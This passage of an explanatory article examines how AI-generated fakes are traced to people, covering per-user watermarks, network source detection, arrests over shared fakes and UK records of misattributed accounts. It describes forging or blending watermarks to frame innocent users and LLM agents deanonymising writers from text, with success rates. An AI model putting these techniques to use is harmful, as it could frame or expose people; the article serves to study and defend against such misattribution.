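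Detection reached full power by about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. Naming the right user at least half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 with about 268 million, or roughly 2.3 more tokens each time the number of users doubled. With 268 million users, a 40-token text would therefore be recognisable as machine-made, but the company would name the wrong user more often than the right one.

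A better decoder can't always close this gap. Suppose that a mark shifts the model's choices by at most Δ per token, measured in nats, the units of information that go with natural logarithms. For a text of n tokens, Li and colleagues prove that any method of naming one of N equally likely users is wrong with a probability of at least

1 − (nΔ + log 2) / log N.

If Δ is 0.05 and a company with a million accounts has 100 tokens, that is 1 − 5.69/13.82, or about 59%. A stealthier mark has a smaller Δ, so the company needs more text.

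In one simulation with 4,096 users, a detector recognised 99% of marked texts of a certain length, but the best guess at the user was right only 28% of the time. An investigator who sees both results in a report could easily take 99% as the chance that the named user is the right one. The company should report the two figures separately and leave out the name if the text is too short to support one.

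### Using one mark for two jobs

A company could also use its user marks to detect AI-generated text, without adding a separate signal for detection. It would check a text against every account and call it machine-made if any of them matched well enough. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, showed that false detections become more likely as the service grows, because each new account gives a human-written text one more chance to match.

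They generated marked and unmarked answers with a 7-billion-parameter language model and varied the number of possible user IDs. The system wrongly detected a watermark in 17.8% of unmarked texts with 20 IDs and in 29.5% with 2,000. These rates are far too high for real use. A company could lower them with a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more marked text and would have to keep tightening the threshold as customers joined.

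Fu and Russell's remedy is to have some tokens carry a general "machine-made" signal and others carry the user's ID. In its strictest form, the system labels a text machine-made only if it detects both signals. In their main test, with 1,000 IDs, this cut false detections from 23.1% to 9.2%, and the rate did not rise as they added IDs. But it leaves fewer tokens to carry the ID, and the share of texts for which the system got everything right, including the user, fell from 75.4% to 71.8%. That would be acceptable for most schools and platforms, since a missed user is easier to put right than a false accusation.

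A false detection of this kind can hurt two people. A student who wrote an essay without help is suspected of cheating, and the system may also name a stranger as the person who generated the essay, because that stranger's key happened to match.

### Marks that someone has forged or blended

A company can calculate how many accidental matches to expect because they follow the laws of chance, but it cannot do this for deliberate matches. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) treats protection against the two as separate properties, and a watermark can have one without the other. A one-in-a-billion chance of a coincidental match offers no protection against someone copying a genuine mark onto something else.

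The forgeries that can frame a developer can also frame one of its customers. People who hold differently marked copies of the same recording can also blend them into one that points to somebody else. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five audio systems in *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*. In the most vulnerable one, attempts to make the blend point to a chosen user who had no part in it succeeded 92% of the time. The company can reject some blends because their bits tend to be less clear than those in a genuine copy. When Liu and colleagues discarded readings in which the decoder's confidence was too low or too uneven, they kept about 95% of the genuine copies, and the attempts to point to the chosen innocent user succeeded at most 4.4% of the time on any system.

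A company can also use marks designed to survive blending. *Beyond Bit Matching* replaces the string of bits with a direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so that a blend still points partly towards everyone who contributed a copy. With ten contributors and a million registered users, the system identified all ten and nobody else in 98% of trials. With 20 contributors, it did so in fewer than 1%.

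Tying the mark to what the picture shows is a promising defence against forged marks. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) combines the user's ID with a perceptual hash of the picture, which stays the same after small changes. If someone moves the mark to a different picture, the hash in the mark won't match the new picture.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, take a similar approach and argue that a detector should also report a forgery when it finds one. A detector that just answers "unmarked" leaves the company unaware that someone is trying to frame it. Theirs gives one of four results:

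- The mark is genuine and fits the picture.
- The picture has no mark.
- The picture has a mark that belongs to different content, so someone has probably forged it.
- The picture has a mark, but heavy processing has made it impossible to check against the content.

A mark should count towards naming an account only if it is genuine and fits the picture. On a standard collection of images, the system accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures and at most 1.8% of forged ones, while an earlier defence accepted up to 55% of the forgeries. These results depend on the company keeping secret both its key and the software that summarises the content.

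When Wang and colleagues' detector finds a forgery, it can also recover the number of the original picture the mark came from. That helps the company investigate, but the original might belong to the forger's account or to the account of someone whose picture the forger found online. The company should not use that evidence to accuse the account holder or rule them out.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* proposes a hidden text mark that lets a company reconstruct what its model originally wrote. If someone adds a threat to a polite letter written by a chatbot, the company can compare the two versions and see that the threat came later. The reconstruction can produce false positives, so a company should check it against its own records.

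A company without any of these designs can do much the same by keeping a copy or a perceptual hash of what each account received. Before it names anyone, it can check whether the account requested the picture and whether the circulating file matches what the service delivered. Even a perfect match will not show who later posted the picture with a threatening caption. If the records cover the right dates and contain no request for the picture, the company should treat the mark as a possible forgery and the account holder as a possible victim.

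## Separate the maker from the people who shared it

When an item has no readable mark, investigators usually start with the accounts that posted it and work backwards. Most of those accounts belong to people who reposted it. A reposter on a public platform has a profile, often with a real name, and a dated post, while the maker may only have sent the file to two friends.

Suppose a boy generates a fake video of a teacher shouting abuse and sends it to two friends over an encrypted app on Monday. One of them posts a screen recording on a public channel on Tuesday and deletes it on Wednesday. On Thursday a girl who saved the recording, and is angry about the fake, posts it again and asks who made it. If the school starts collecting copies on Friday, hers will be the earliest it finds because she left it up. The school can't read the private messages, and the screen recording has no provenance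 record.

*Source Detection in Complex Networks* (Zhan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for tracing anything that spreads, from diseases to rumours. They warn that the source may not be the first reported case, or the most central or influential participant. Even a path that includes every post investigators collected may omit earlier posts or activity on other platforms. If the source is missing from the data, a method that searches only the data will name someone else.

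This happened with ordinary false text in 2024. After a knife attack killed three girls in Southport, England, a made-up name for the attacker spread across social media. Police arrested a woman whose post was among the earliest to include it. She said she had copied the name from another post, which had since disappeared, and the police eventually took no further action.

### Rebuilding the path

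To rebuild the path a picture took, investigators first have to find its copies. Software can search for near-duplicates, which differ only by a crop, a filter or a change of size. But according to *Beyond Pixels* (2018), most of these methods only determine whether two pictures match, not which one is the original.

Researchers then put the copies in order by building a family tree, called an image phylogeny tree. For each pair, software estimates how well it could turn one picture into the other by cropping, resizing or compressing it. The scores differ by direction, because software can easily crop a full picture but can't recover what a crop left out. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (2018) describes an algorithm, oriented Kruskal, that uses these scores to link the copies into a probable tree with the original at the root. This kind of tree assumes a single original, but a fake that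 puts a classmate's face on a stranger's body has at least two, so newer methods allow a picture to have several parents.

Compression also leaves traces, because JPEG, the usual format for photographs, discards some detail each time a program saves a picture. *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) uses these traces to tell a modified picture from its source, since the modified picture shows two rounds of compression and the source shows only the first. Its system can reconstruct image histories in collections of ten million.

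These clues show the order of the files, which may differ from the order in which people had them. If the maker emails the original file to a friend and posts a compressed copy in public, and the friend later posts the original, the friend's post will sit closer to the root of the tree than the maker's.

Platform logs are better evidence of timing than screenshots, which may show another time zone or an altered date. Logs may also cover posts that users have deleted. However, a log starts with the upload, so it can show that an account uploaded a file at 18:04 but not whether the user generated it at 18:00 or received it from someone else.

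### Guessing the source from who has the item

Sometimes investigators know who has an item and who is connected to whom, but not when anyone received it. In *Rumors in a Network*, Shah and Zaman (2009) worked out how well anyone could find the source from this information alone.

In their model, one person starts a rumour. Everyone who has it passes it to each of their contacts after a random delay, and nobody forgets it. For each person who has the rumour, the method counts the orders in which it could have spread from that person to everyone else. Shah and Zaman call this number the person's rumour centrality. If the network is a tree, meaning that there is only one route between any two people, the rumour centrality of a person v is

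R(v) = N! / (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_N),

where N is the number of people who have the rumour. Each T belongs to one of them and counts that person plus everyone who must have received the rumour through them if it started with v.

Take five people, A to E. A knows B and C, and B also knows D and E. If A started the rumour, A's T is 5, because everyone received it through A. B's T is 3 (B, D and E), and the others each have a T of 1. The number of possible orders is 5!/(5 × 3) = 120/15 = 8. The table gives the result for each person. The last column assumes that all five were equally likely to be the source beforehand, and that everyone in the wider network has the same number of contacts, which makes every order equally probable.

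| Supposed source | Possible orders | Probability of being the source |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 43% |
| A | 8 | 29% |
| D | 3 | 11% |
| E | 3 | 11% |
| C | 2 | 7% |

B is the best candidate, but an investigator who accused B would be wrong 57% of the time.

B ranks first because B is in the middle. Shah and Zaman prove that on a tree, the person with the highest rumour centrality also has the shortest total distance to everyone else. Rumour centrality is therefore a poor guide to who started a rumour if a popular reposter did most of the spreading. Zhan and colleagues describe research on real rumours that started with accounts away from the centre of the spread, a pattern known as source skewness.

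Shah and Zaman also calculated how often the method names the true source after a rumour has spread widely. On a line, where everyone has two contacts, the probability falls towards zero. If everyone has three contacts, it is exactly 1/4. With more contacts it stays above zero but can't exceed 1/2. They later found the exact value for any number of contacts d from three upwards. As Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, show, it is

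α_d = d × I(1/(d − 2), (d − 1)/(d − 2)) − (d − 1),

where I(a, b) is the probability that a random number from a beta distribution with parameters a and b is below 1/2. The formula gives 0.25 for three contacts and about 0.27 for four. As d grows, the value approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. On these networks, then, the best possible method names the wrong person at least 69% of the time, even though it knows everyone who has the rumour and all their connections.

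The limit is 1/2 because, once the source has told one other person, the network looks the same from both positions, so the later pattern can't be used to tell them apart. The method is therefore exactly as likely to name the first recipient as the source. If each person has three contacts, the paper's formula gives a 25% chance of naming the source, 25% for the first recipient and about 19% for the next.

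The method does much better on networks where the number of people at each distance from the source rises slowly. If that number rises only polynomially and the source has enough branches of similar size, the probability of finding the source approaches 1. In friendship networks, the number usually rises much faster.

Shah and Zaman also simulated rumours that reached 400 members of less regular networks. The method found the exact source in 16% of runs on an artificial "small-world" network, where a few long-range links connect distant groups, and in 3% on a map of the US power grid. A random guess would be right 0.25% of the time. Most wrong answers were within a few links of the source. That would help an investigator decide where to ask questions, but the source's innocent friends are also within a few links.

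### What timestamps add

Even a partial set of times improves the search considerably. Zhu, Chen and Ying (2014), in *Locating Contagion Sources in Networks with Partial Timestamps*, rule out anyone whose known time is later than somebody else's. For each remaining candidate, their software builds a path that starts with that person and fits the known times. It then adds up a cost over every step from one person v to the next person w:

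cost = Σ (t_w − t_v − μ)²,

where t is the time at which each person received the item and μ is the typical delay. A path with very long or very short gaps has a high cost, so the software ranks candidates with low-cost paths as more likely sources.

Zhu and colleagues simulated spreads to 200 members of a network and revealed when 100 of them were reached, never including the source. On a map of the Internet's component networks, their method ranked the source among the top 20 candidates in 76% of runs, compared with 15% for rumour centrality. On the power grid, the figures were 98% and 39%. Early times helped more than late ones, so an investigation loses the most when the earliest posters delete their posts, and they may have the strongest reason to do so.

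They also tested their methods on real posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, that had been shared more than 1,500 times. Given 30% of the sharing times, their better method ranked the original poster in the top tenth of candidates for about 64% of the posts in a balanced sample. For a post with 1,500 sharers, the top tenth is 150 people. Zhu and colleagues think it is too ambitious to expect a single name from such limited data, and offer the ranking as a guide for further inquiry.

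If some participants are missing from the data, the method ranks people by how likely they are to be the earliest one observed, so the top-ranked person would be the first known poster. The Weibo test counted whoever wrote the original post as the source, so it did not check whether that person had made the content or found it elsewhere.

Several people may also upload the same file independently, for instance after seeing it in one private chat. A method that assumes a single source could then wrongly identify someone between them in the network who only received it. To avoid this, Tang, Ji and Tay (2017), in *Estimating Infection Sources in Networks Using Partial Timestamps*, split the network into clusters of candidates and look for a source in each. In their tests, the estimated sources were within a few links of the true ones, using only a small share of the timestamps.

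### When someone else writes the caption

An investigation can also go too far back and blame the person who made a harmless part of a harmful post. If a stranger captions a travel blogger's street scene "I know your address", the system that Guan and colleagues designed would trace that threat to the blogger.

The classifier converts the picture and caption into lists of numbers, measures how well they agree and where they differ, and estimates the probability that the pair is harmful. Its accuracy approached 95% in validation, but even a perfect classifier would identify the blogger, because the calculation doesn't include the account that combined the picture and caption.

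Guan and colleagues argue for tracing through the picture partly because the original poster may have deleted their account. But if the stranger deletes their account after making the threat, the blogger, who had no reason to delete anything, may be the only person left to name. A safer system would first look up who posted the picture with the caption, and use the mark only to learn where the picture came from. If the two accounts differ, the blogger is a possible witness who might know who copied the picture.

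C2PA (2024), the coalition behind the main standard for provenance records, assessed how its own standard could cause harm. It found that someone could misuse media with provenance records to implicate a person in inciting violence. It also warned that people may be unable to contest a misleading result, and rated that problem high on all five of its scales, including severity and likelihood.

### Arrests over shared fakes

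Police often announce an arrest before they have shown what the suspect did. In October 2026 a video circulated that appeared to be CCTV footage of a police officer harassing a woman at a protest in Delhi. Police said it was AI-generated and arrested a man from the neighbouring state of Haryana. Hindustan Times' *Haryana man, 24, arrested for deepfake CCTV image of cop harassing journalist* (2026) reports that the force's social media cell had flagged AI-generated reels and posters on Instagram and Facebook.

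webindia123's *Delhi* (2026) reports in its headline that police held the man for allegedly circulating the video, but the officer it quotes also accused him of making it. The officer said the man ran the channel that had posted the video and had admitted under questioning to making such videos with AI tools to turn protesters against the police. Police had seized his phone but not yet analysed it, and were still looking for accomplices. The public evidence therefore consisted of his control of the channel and the police's account of a confession. Indian law generally bars prosecutors from using a confession to a police officer against the accused at trial, so a charge of making the video would need other evidence, such as files on the phone.

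The police also had an interest in the result, because three women who identified themselves as journalists had complained that officers manhandled and sexually harassed them on the day of the protest. The video may well be fake, but the police are a poor choice to decide that alone.

In July 2026 police in the Indian city of Surat took one day to arrest a man over a Facebook post that paid tribute to a girl at a Delhi protest. Police said that no such incident had occurred and that someone had fabricated the post to stir up unrest. They identified the man as the account's operator and alleged that he had circulated the post. They did not say that AI was involved. Prokerala's headline, *Gujarat Police nab video creator for sharing doctored social media content* (2026), could easily be read to mean that he had made the fake, but "video creator" refers to his work making fashion videos.

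In December 2024, unidentified men in Kenya seized Billy Mwangi, 24, after an account linked to him shared an apparently AI-generated picture of President William Ruto in a coffin. Police denied holding him. He returned home in January 2025 without being charged, so no court examined whether he had made the picture, shared it or done neither.

In Pakistan, the Federal Investigation Agency arrested several people in January 2025 for allegedly spreading AI-generated images of Maryam Nawaz, the chief minister of Punjab, with the president of the United Arab Emirates. That accusation doesn't establish who generated the images. The same agency had arrested a man in Lahore in August 2024 over a web article that repeated the false name from the Southport case. His lawyer said he had copied the claim from social media. Investigators told the court they had found no evidence against him, and the court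 discharged him within about a week.

### India's first-originator rule

India has tried to use the law to trace content shared in private messages. Under its 2021 rules for internet companies, a messaging service with more than five million registered users must identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or an authorised government body orders it to. Such orders are allowed only for serious offences, such as those involving national security, public order or sexual abuse material, and only when no less intrusive method would work. The service does not have to hand over the contents of any message.

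One clause misattributes items whose first originator is outside India, because it treats the first person to send the item within India as the originator. If a man in Dubai makes a fake and sends it to his cousin in Kochi, who forwards it, the law treats the cousin as the first originator.

WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021. It argued that it would have to keep a trace of every message, because nobody can know in advance which message an order will concern. It said this would violate users' right to privacy and break end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. In 2024 its lawyer told the court that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break encryption.

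WhatsApp also warned that someone who downloads a picture from a website and sends it to a friend, or sends a screenshot of it, would count as its originator.

The government replied that the right to privacy is not absolute, that orders would be a last resort in serious cases, and that the companies were free to find a technical method that preserved encryption. These arguments address privacy but leave the objection about reposters unanswered, because even a perfect trace would show only who first sent that copy on that service. If the maker had used a different app, WhatsApp's records would start with a reposter.

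India added rules on synthetic content in February 2026. Services that generate realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results and, where technically feasible, embed lasting metadata with an identifier for the service. Large social platforms must ask uploaders to declare whether an item is synthetic, and check the answer. These measures could help an investigator establish whether an item is synthetic and which tool made it, but they don't identify the person who made it. The declaration doesn't distinguish the maker from someone reposting the item, since both, if honest, would give the same answer.

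The 2026 rules also cut the time platforms have to obey a government or court takedown order from 36 hours to three. Digital rights groups object that this leaves no time for careful human review. Officials say that fakes spread too quickly for the old limit and that platforms have the technology to act faster.

### Making and sharing as separate offences

Making a fake and sharing it can be different crimes. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it an offence, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one. The Act does not make generating the image an offence, so a maker who keeps it private does not break that law, while a reposter might. England and Wales have separate offences of sharing, creating and requesting intimate images without consent. Australia's federal law sets a maximum of six years in prison for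 sending sexual deepfakes without consent, and seven if the sender also created or altered them. An Australian court that mistook a reposter for the maker would expose that person to the higher maximum sentence for something they had not done.

Other laws cover both making and sharing in one offence. India's penal code punishes anyone who "makes, publishes or circulates" certain kinds of false information to cause alarm or hostility. Police can bring that charge without deciding whether the suspect made the item, which may be one reason arrest announcements are so vague on that point. The law exempts people who had reasonable grounds to believe the information and acted in good faith.

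Whether a reposter is guilty therefore often depends on what they knew. Pakistan amended its cybercrime law in 2025 to punish people who intentionally spread information that they know, or have reason to believe, is false and likely to cause fear or unrest. Someone who shared the Delhi video to expose police misconduct, believing it was real CCTV footage, did not make it and would have a good defence to a charge of knowingly spreading a fake. But a boy who forwards a nude picture of a classmate may be guilty whether he thinks it is real or fake, because the offence usually depends on her lack of consent.

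Proving that someone made a fake takes different evidence from proving that they shared it. To show that someone shared it, police need the platform's record of the post, proof of who was using the account, and often evidence of what that person knew, such as earlier messages about the fake. To show that someone made it, they need evidence of its production, such as a request in an AI company's logs or working files on a device. If police have only the post, the charge and the press statement should say that the suspect is accused of sharing the fake.

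## Link an account to a person

A charge of making or sharing a fake depends on showing who was using an account. A watermark or a platform's log may give investigators a username or customer number, but they then have to work out who was using it at the time. Each step relies on a record that a company kept for its own purposes, and on someone copying the details correctly into the next request.

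Britain publishes unusually detailed evidence of how attempts to link an account to a person go wrong. Police there need authorisation to obtain communications data, which covers the who, when and where of a communication but not its contents. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the system and describes the worst mistakes, in anonymised form, in its annual reports. Many of the cases predate AI image generators, but police would trace a generator's user through the same kinds of record.

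### From a username to an address

Suppose an image service finds that one of its accounts requested a fake image at 18:04 on 3 July. The service may hold the name, email address and phone number that the customer gave, a payment record and a log of sign-ins. A customer can easily invent a name. A bank card is better evidence, but it identifies the person who paid, who may be the user's parent. Free accounts have no payment record. Investigators therefore often depend on the sign-in log, which lists the internet address (IP address) used for each sign-in.

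Investigators may already be looking at the wrong account. In a case from IPCO's report for 2017, a mother told police about sexualised messages sent to a young child on social media. The suspect's username ended in a dot followed by 11. The officer who requested the records left out the dot, and further requests based on the wrong username led police to the home of an innocent man, whom they arrested and interviewed. The events began in 2013 and the arrest came in 2016, but IPCO did not hear of the mistake until September 2017.

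To find the mistake, somebody had to compare the username in the request with the one in the mother's complaint. Repeating the later steps would probably not have revealed it, since every sign-in by the wrong account might have led to the same innocent man.

Similar mistakes can happen wherever people copy details by hand. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes an officer who could not paste an email address into the incident log and mistyped it, so the provider returned another account's activity. The *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner*, from IPCO's predecessor IOCCO, describes a blackmail inquiry in which a key witness statement contained the wrong phone number. Police visited the address of that number's subscriber, heard that the occupiers seemed to be abroad, and listed the subscriber as wanted on the Police National Computer.

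Once investigators have the right IP address, they ask the internet company which customer was using it. Broadband companies often move addresses between customers, so the request has to give the exact time. Many logs use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is an hour behind British clocks in summer. The image requested at 18:04 in London would appear in such a log at 17:04, and an officer who entered 17:04 as British time would ask about a time an hour too early. Usually the same customer has the address at both times and nobody notices the mistake. If the address moved to another customer in between, the company will name someone with no connection to the case.

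The answer to a request containing an error will look normal. Unlike payment card numbers, IP addresses have no check digit that makes a number with one mistyped digit invalid, and a mistyped address often belongs to somebody. In another case from 2019, police were tracing a person who had uploaded indecent images of children. A staff member obtaining the customer's details selected 2019 instead of 2018 as the year, and IPCO reports that police got a warrant and arrested an innocent customer. In a grooming inquiry described in the 2017 report, an officer swapped the times and dates of two IP addresses, and police took statements from two unconnected families.

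Many customers can also share one IP address at the same second, especially on mobile networks, because the older type of address is in short supply. The network tells their connections apart by port number. If the image service logged the address without the port, the network may be able to supply only a list of everyone who was using that address. If one person on the list goes to the victim's school, that person is a better lead, but the address record fits everyone on the list equally well.

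A maker can also hide behind someone else's connection. A virtual private network (VPN) relays traffic through its own computers, so the log shows the VPN company's address. Some services relay traffic through ordinary people's devices, so the log leads to a household that may know nothing about it. An app may have caused a similar error at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports a finding by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) that GCHQ had linked phone numbers or online accounts to the wrong people, who came under suspicion of terrorism. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them, copied their devices and took their biometrics. IPCO blamed an unnamed app that worked in an unusual way and said GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem.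 Martin suggests that such an app might route traffic through other users' devices.

The internet company can also make mistakes. In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), telecoms companies account for 360 of the 1,730 errors that led to the disclosure of data. One company's retrieval system produced anomalies in records sent to every police force, though IPCO concluded that nobody had suffered harm. In a grooming inquiry, a company supplied an IP address that its system had cut short and said so in a declaration attached to the data. Officers still visited the property it led to and questioned the occupants. A record can also correctly name an account holder who no longer lives at the property, for example when a tenant moves out and leaves the broadband contract running.

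### From an address to the person at the keyboard

The customer record names whoever signed the contract. If four people live in the house and nothing else distinguishes them, the named customer has a one in four chance of being the user, or less if visitors and neighbours know the Wi-Fi password. In the 2017 grooming inquiry, officers believed, based on the suspect's profile, that he used other people's broadband, so even a correct trace might have led to a stranger's router.

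To get from the household to a person, police usually examine devices. They can look for a saved login to the account, the photograph that the maker uploaded, the finished fake, or a browser history that matches the service's log. Finding these on a phone is good evidence that the maker used that phone, but it doesn't show who had it at 18:04. If its owner sent a friend a personal message from it at 18:03, the owner was probably still using it a minute later. For a shared family computer, police need more, such as separate user profiles or evidence of who was at home.

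Someone may also have stolen the account. People reuse passwords that have leaked from other sites or type them into fake login pages, and malware can copy the browser cookie that keeps a user signed in. The provider's log will often show an unfamiliar device or a distant IP address, but an investigator who asks only for the customer's name and address won't see it. Investigators should also ask for the sign-in history for several weeks before and after the request that produced the content. This history won't reveal a classmate who picked up an unlocked phone, because the device and perhaps the connection will be the usual ones.

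### How often the trace fails

The report for 2017 covers 33 investigations into potentially serious errors, and IPCO classed 24 of them as serious. Human error caused 19 of those and technical faults caused the other five. In 11 cases police searched the homes of unconnected people or arrested them, and 19 people were arrested or interviewed. In another seven cases officers visited ten people with no sustainable link to the investigation. The other six cases involved delays in checking on someone who might have been at risk.

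Later totals look much lower:

| Year | Cases investigated | Cases classed as serious |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 24 |
| 2020 | 29 | 4 |
| 2023 | 11 | 2 |
| 2024 | 9 | 0 |

Much of the fall comes from a change in the test. In 2017 a case could count as serious if police had relied on wrong data and done something that affected a person badly, and IPCO's examples included a visit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the error must have caused the person "significant prejudice or harm" (McNamara, 2019, *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*). The later counts use this stricter test. The four cases from 2020 met it, and all four involved finding the customer behind an IP address, according to *Report published on use of covert powers* (Jacques, 2022). The two from 2023 were a wrongful arrest and a case about the seizure of migrants' phones (IPCO, 2025, *Publication of Investigatory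 Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*).

In 2024 officers went to the wrong address in four of the nine cases. IPCO decided that the people there had not suffered significant harm, and noted that the police were trying to help people in crisis. Three of the visits were for that purpose. In the fourth, the grooming inquiry, police questioned people about a crime they had nothing to do with. All four visits could have counted as serious under the 2017 test.

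Authorities made 345,567 authorisations for communications data in 2024, so the four visits were about one for every 86,000 authorisations. For 2025, EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) gives 346,998 authorisations and four errors that met the legal definition of serious. Those errors were counted across all the powers that IPCO oversees, so the rate for communications data was at most about one in 87,000.

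Smaller errors are far more common. There were 1,730 reportable errors in 2024, equal to 0.50% of authorisations. An incorrect identifier, such as a phone number or username, caused 42% of the errors, and a wrong date or time caused 27%. The specialist staff who obtain data for investigators made most of the date and time errors, perhaps because they enter most of the requests. IPCO says staff usually notice a wrong digit before it does any harm.

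The error rate of one in 86,000 is probably too optimistic for an inquiry into a fake. It covers every kind of communications data, while IPCO still considers tracing an IP address to a property or person the biggest risk of a serious error. It also includes only the mistakes that somebody discovered. British police have a set of checks, called the Error Reduction Strategy, in which colleagues review each other's traces. A school or employer that identifies a pupil or employee from a network log may have no second person to check the result.

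### When the mistake comes to light

Police may search a home long before anyone suspects an error. According to IPCO's report for 2017, investigators "not infrequently" considered the possibility of an error only after finding nothing suspicious on the seized devices. Examining computers and phones can take a long time, and meanwhile the suspect's family, neighbours and employer may learn what the case is about. IPCO listed children at risk of being taken into care, people suspended or dismissed from their jobs, and bail conditions that forced suspects to leave home.

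In a 2018 case, police investigated a complaint about defamatory social media posts, much like a complaint about a fake. They obtained records about the accounts behind the posts, but somebody misread the results, and IPCO reports that officers searched an innocent family's home and seized every internet device.

Finding nothing on a suspect's devices may be a weaker sign that police have the wrong person when the crime involves AI. If police expect a collection of indecent images and don't find one, they have a reason to recheck the records. But someone can make a fake on a website and leave very little on their own phone, so police may not be surprised to find nothing. Investigators should therefore compare every identifier, date and time zone with the original log before they seek a warrant.

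The Commissioner must tell the victim of an error only if a public authority made it, it caused significant harm, and telling them is in the public interest. In 2017 the Commissioner told eight people. McNamara worked out that they may have been all the people arrested or searched whose cases were no longer under investigation, if two identically worded entries in the report describe the same case. The next year the Commissioner found eight serious errors and, according to IPCO, told those affected that they could seek redress from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

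Most people affected by an error never learn of it, according to IPCO's 2018 report. The law's definition of a serious error excludes errors by telecoms companies, however much harm they do. If an internet company gives police the wrong customer's name, the Commissioner has no duty to tell the person police then arrest. IPCO instead sends a summary to the data protection regulator, which can take action against the company.

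### What AI companies can disclose

A company that runs an AI service may hold the same kinds of account, payment and sign-in records as a social network, along with the text of each prompt and the model's answer. In the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, investigators can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, sign-in times, IP addresses and means of payment. They generally need a search warrant to obtain the contents of conversations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out the same requirements in its published policy on government requests. It reported receiving 71 requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosing information from 132 accounts.

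In October 2025 Forbes described the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal agents were investigating the suspected administrator of a child abuse website, who told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some harmless requests and answers, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant sought the account holder's identity, payment details and other conversations. The agents had already identified the suspect from personal details he let slip, so they did not need the data to find him, but the company's records could serve as a separate check on the identification.

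Searching the logs for the account that made a request is riskier when there is no suspect, because several customers may have typed the same short question and the search would return all of them. A matching long answer or picture is much better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same one twice.

Even an exact match identifies only the account, though other conversations in its history may help show who was using it. If the request for a fake came between two questions about the account holder's chemistry homework, a stranger is unlikely to have typed it. But a brother who shares the account could still have typed it, since all users' conversations may appear in a single history.

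Sometimes the account belongs to a developer whose app sends its customers' requests to an AI model. The AI company's log may then identify the developer, who could have thousands of customers and no knowledge of the request. Someone who steals the developer's access key can also send requests that appear to come from the developer. Investigators would need the app's own logs to trace the request further, and a small developer may not have kept them.

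Investigators also have limited time, because companies delete some records. OpenAI has said that it normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. US investigators can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can extend that once. They should ask for the sign-in log as well as the conversation, since an innocent account holder may need it to show that the request came from a device they never owned.

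## Name an author from the writing itself

Sometimes there are no records to preserve. Suppose someone uses an open model on a home computer to generate an abusive story about a teacher, then leaves printed copies in a school corridor. The school has no account log, IP address or upload to trace, only the text.

The traditional way to name an author from words alone is to compare a disputed text with samples from a few suspects. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace did this for the disputed *Federalist* papers, counting how often Alexander Hamilton and James Madison each used common words such as "upon". AI models can now name an author without samples or even a list of suspects. A model may recognise a writer's style and subjects from its training data, or it may extract clues from the text and search for a person who fits them.

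### Recalling a writer

During training, a model processes a huge amount of web text, much of it next to the author's name or username. It can learn to associate a name with certain subjects, spellings and turns of phrase, and later produce that name when given a new text with the same features.

Desai and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with texts that had never been public or had appeared after the models' training data ended. They gave a model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, and they told it to give its best answer even when unsure.

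The largest set came from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference where 3,342 researchers wrote 15,136 anonymous paper reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of them. That figure allows for abbreviated first names and missing middle names; requiring an exact match lowers it to 50.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named 22.3% correctly.

Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words each. It did much better with frequent posters. It was right for 69% of comments from accounts with more than 500 posts in the same forum over a year, compared with 13% from accounts with one to 50 and 2% from accounts with none. A correct username identifies only an account, so an investigator would still have to find out who was using it.

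The models' explanations include clues from both style and content. Fable 5.2 identified one journal reviewer from the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist view of how economic growth affects happiness, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. Self-citation is a much cruder clue. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time when public reviews cited the reviewer's own work, and 17% of the time when they did not.

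Desai and colleagues tested how well a model could identify authors from the subject alone. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the topics of 34 recent papers and asked who worked on such problems. It named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it succeeded for 76% of the papers. The subject therefore explains much of the model's success, at least in research, where few people work on any one problem.

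### Searching for a matching profile

A model may be able to identify a writer even if it has never encountered their style. If the writer has mentioned a home town, a rare job and a dog's name in different posts, the model can search the web for those details together.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for 86, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

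For larger tests they replaced the agent with a fixed procedure in four stages:

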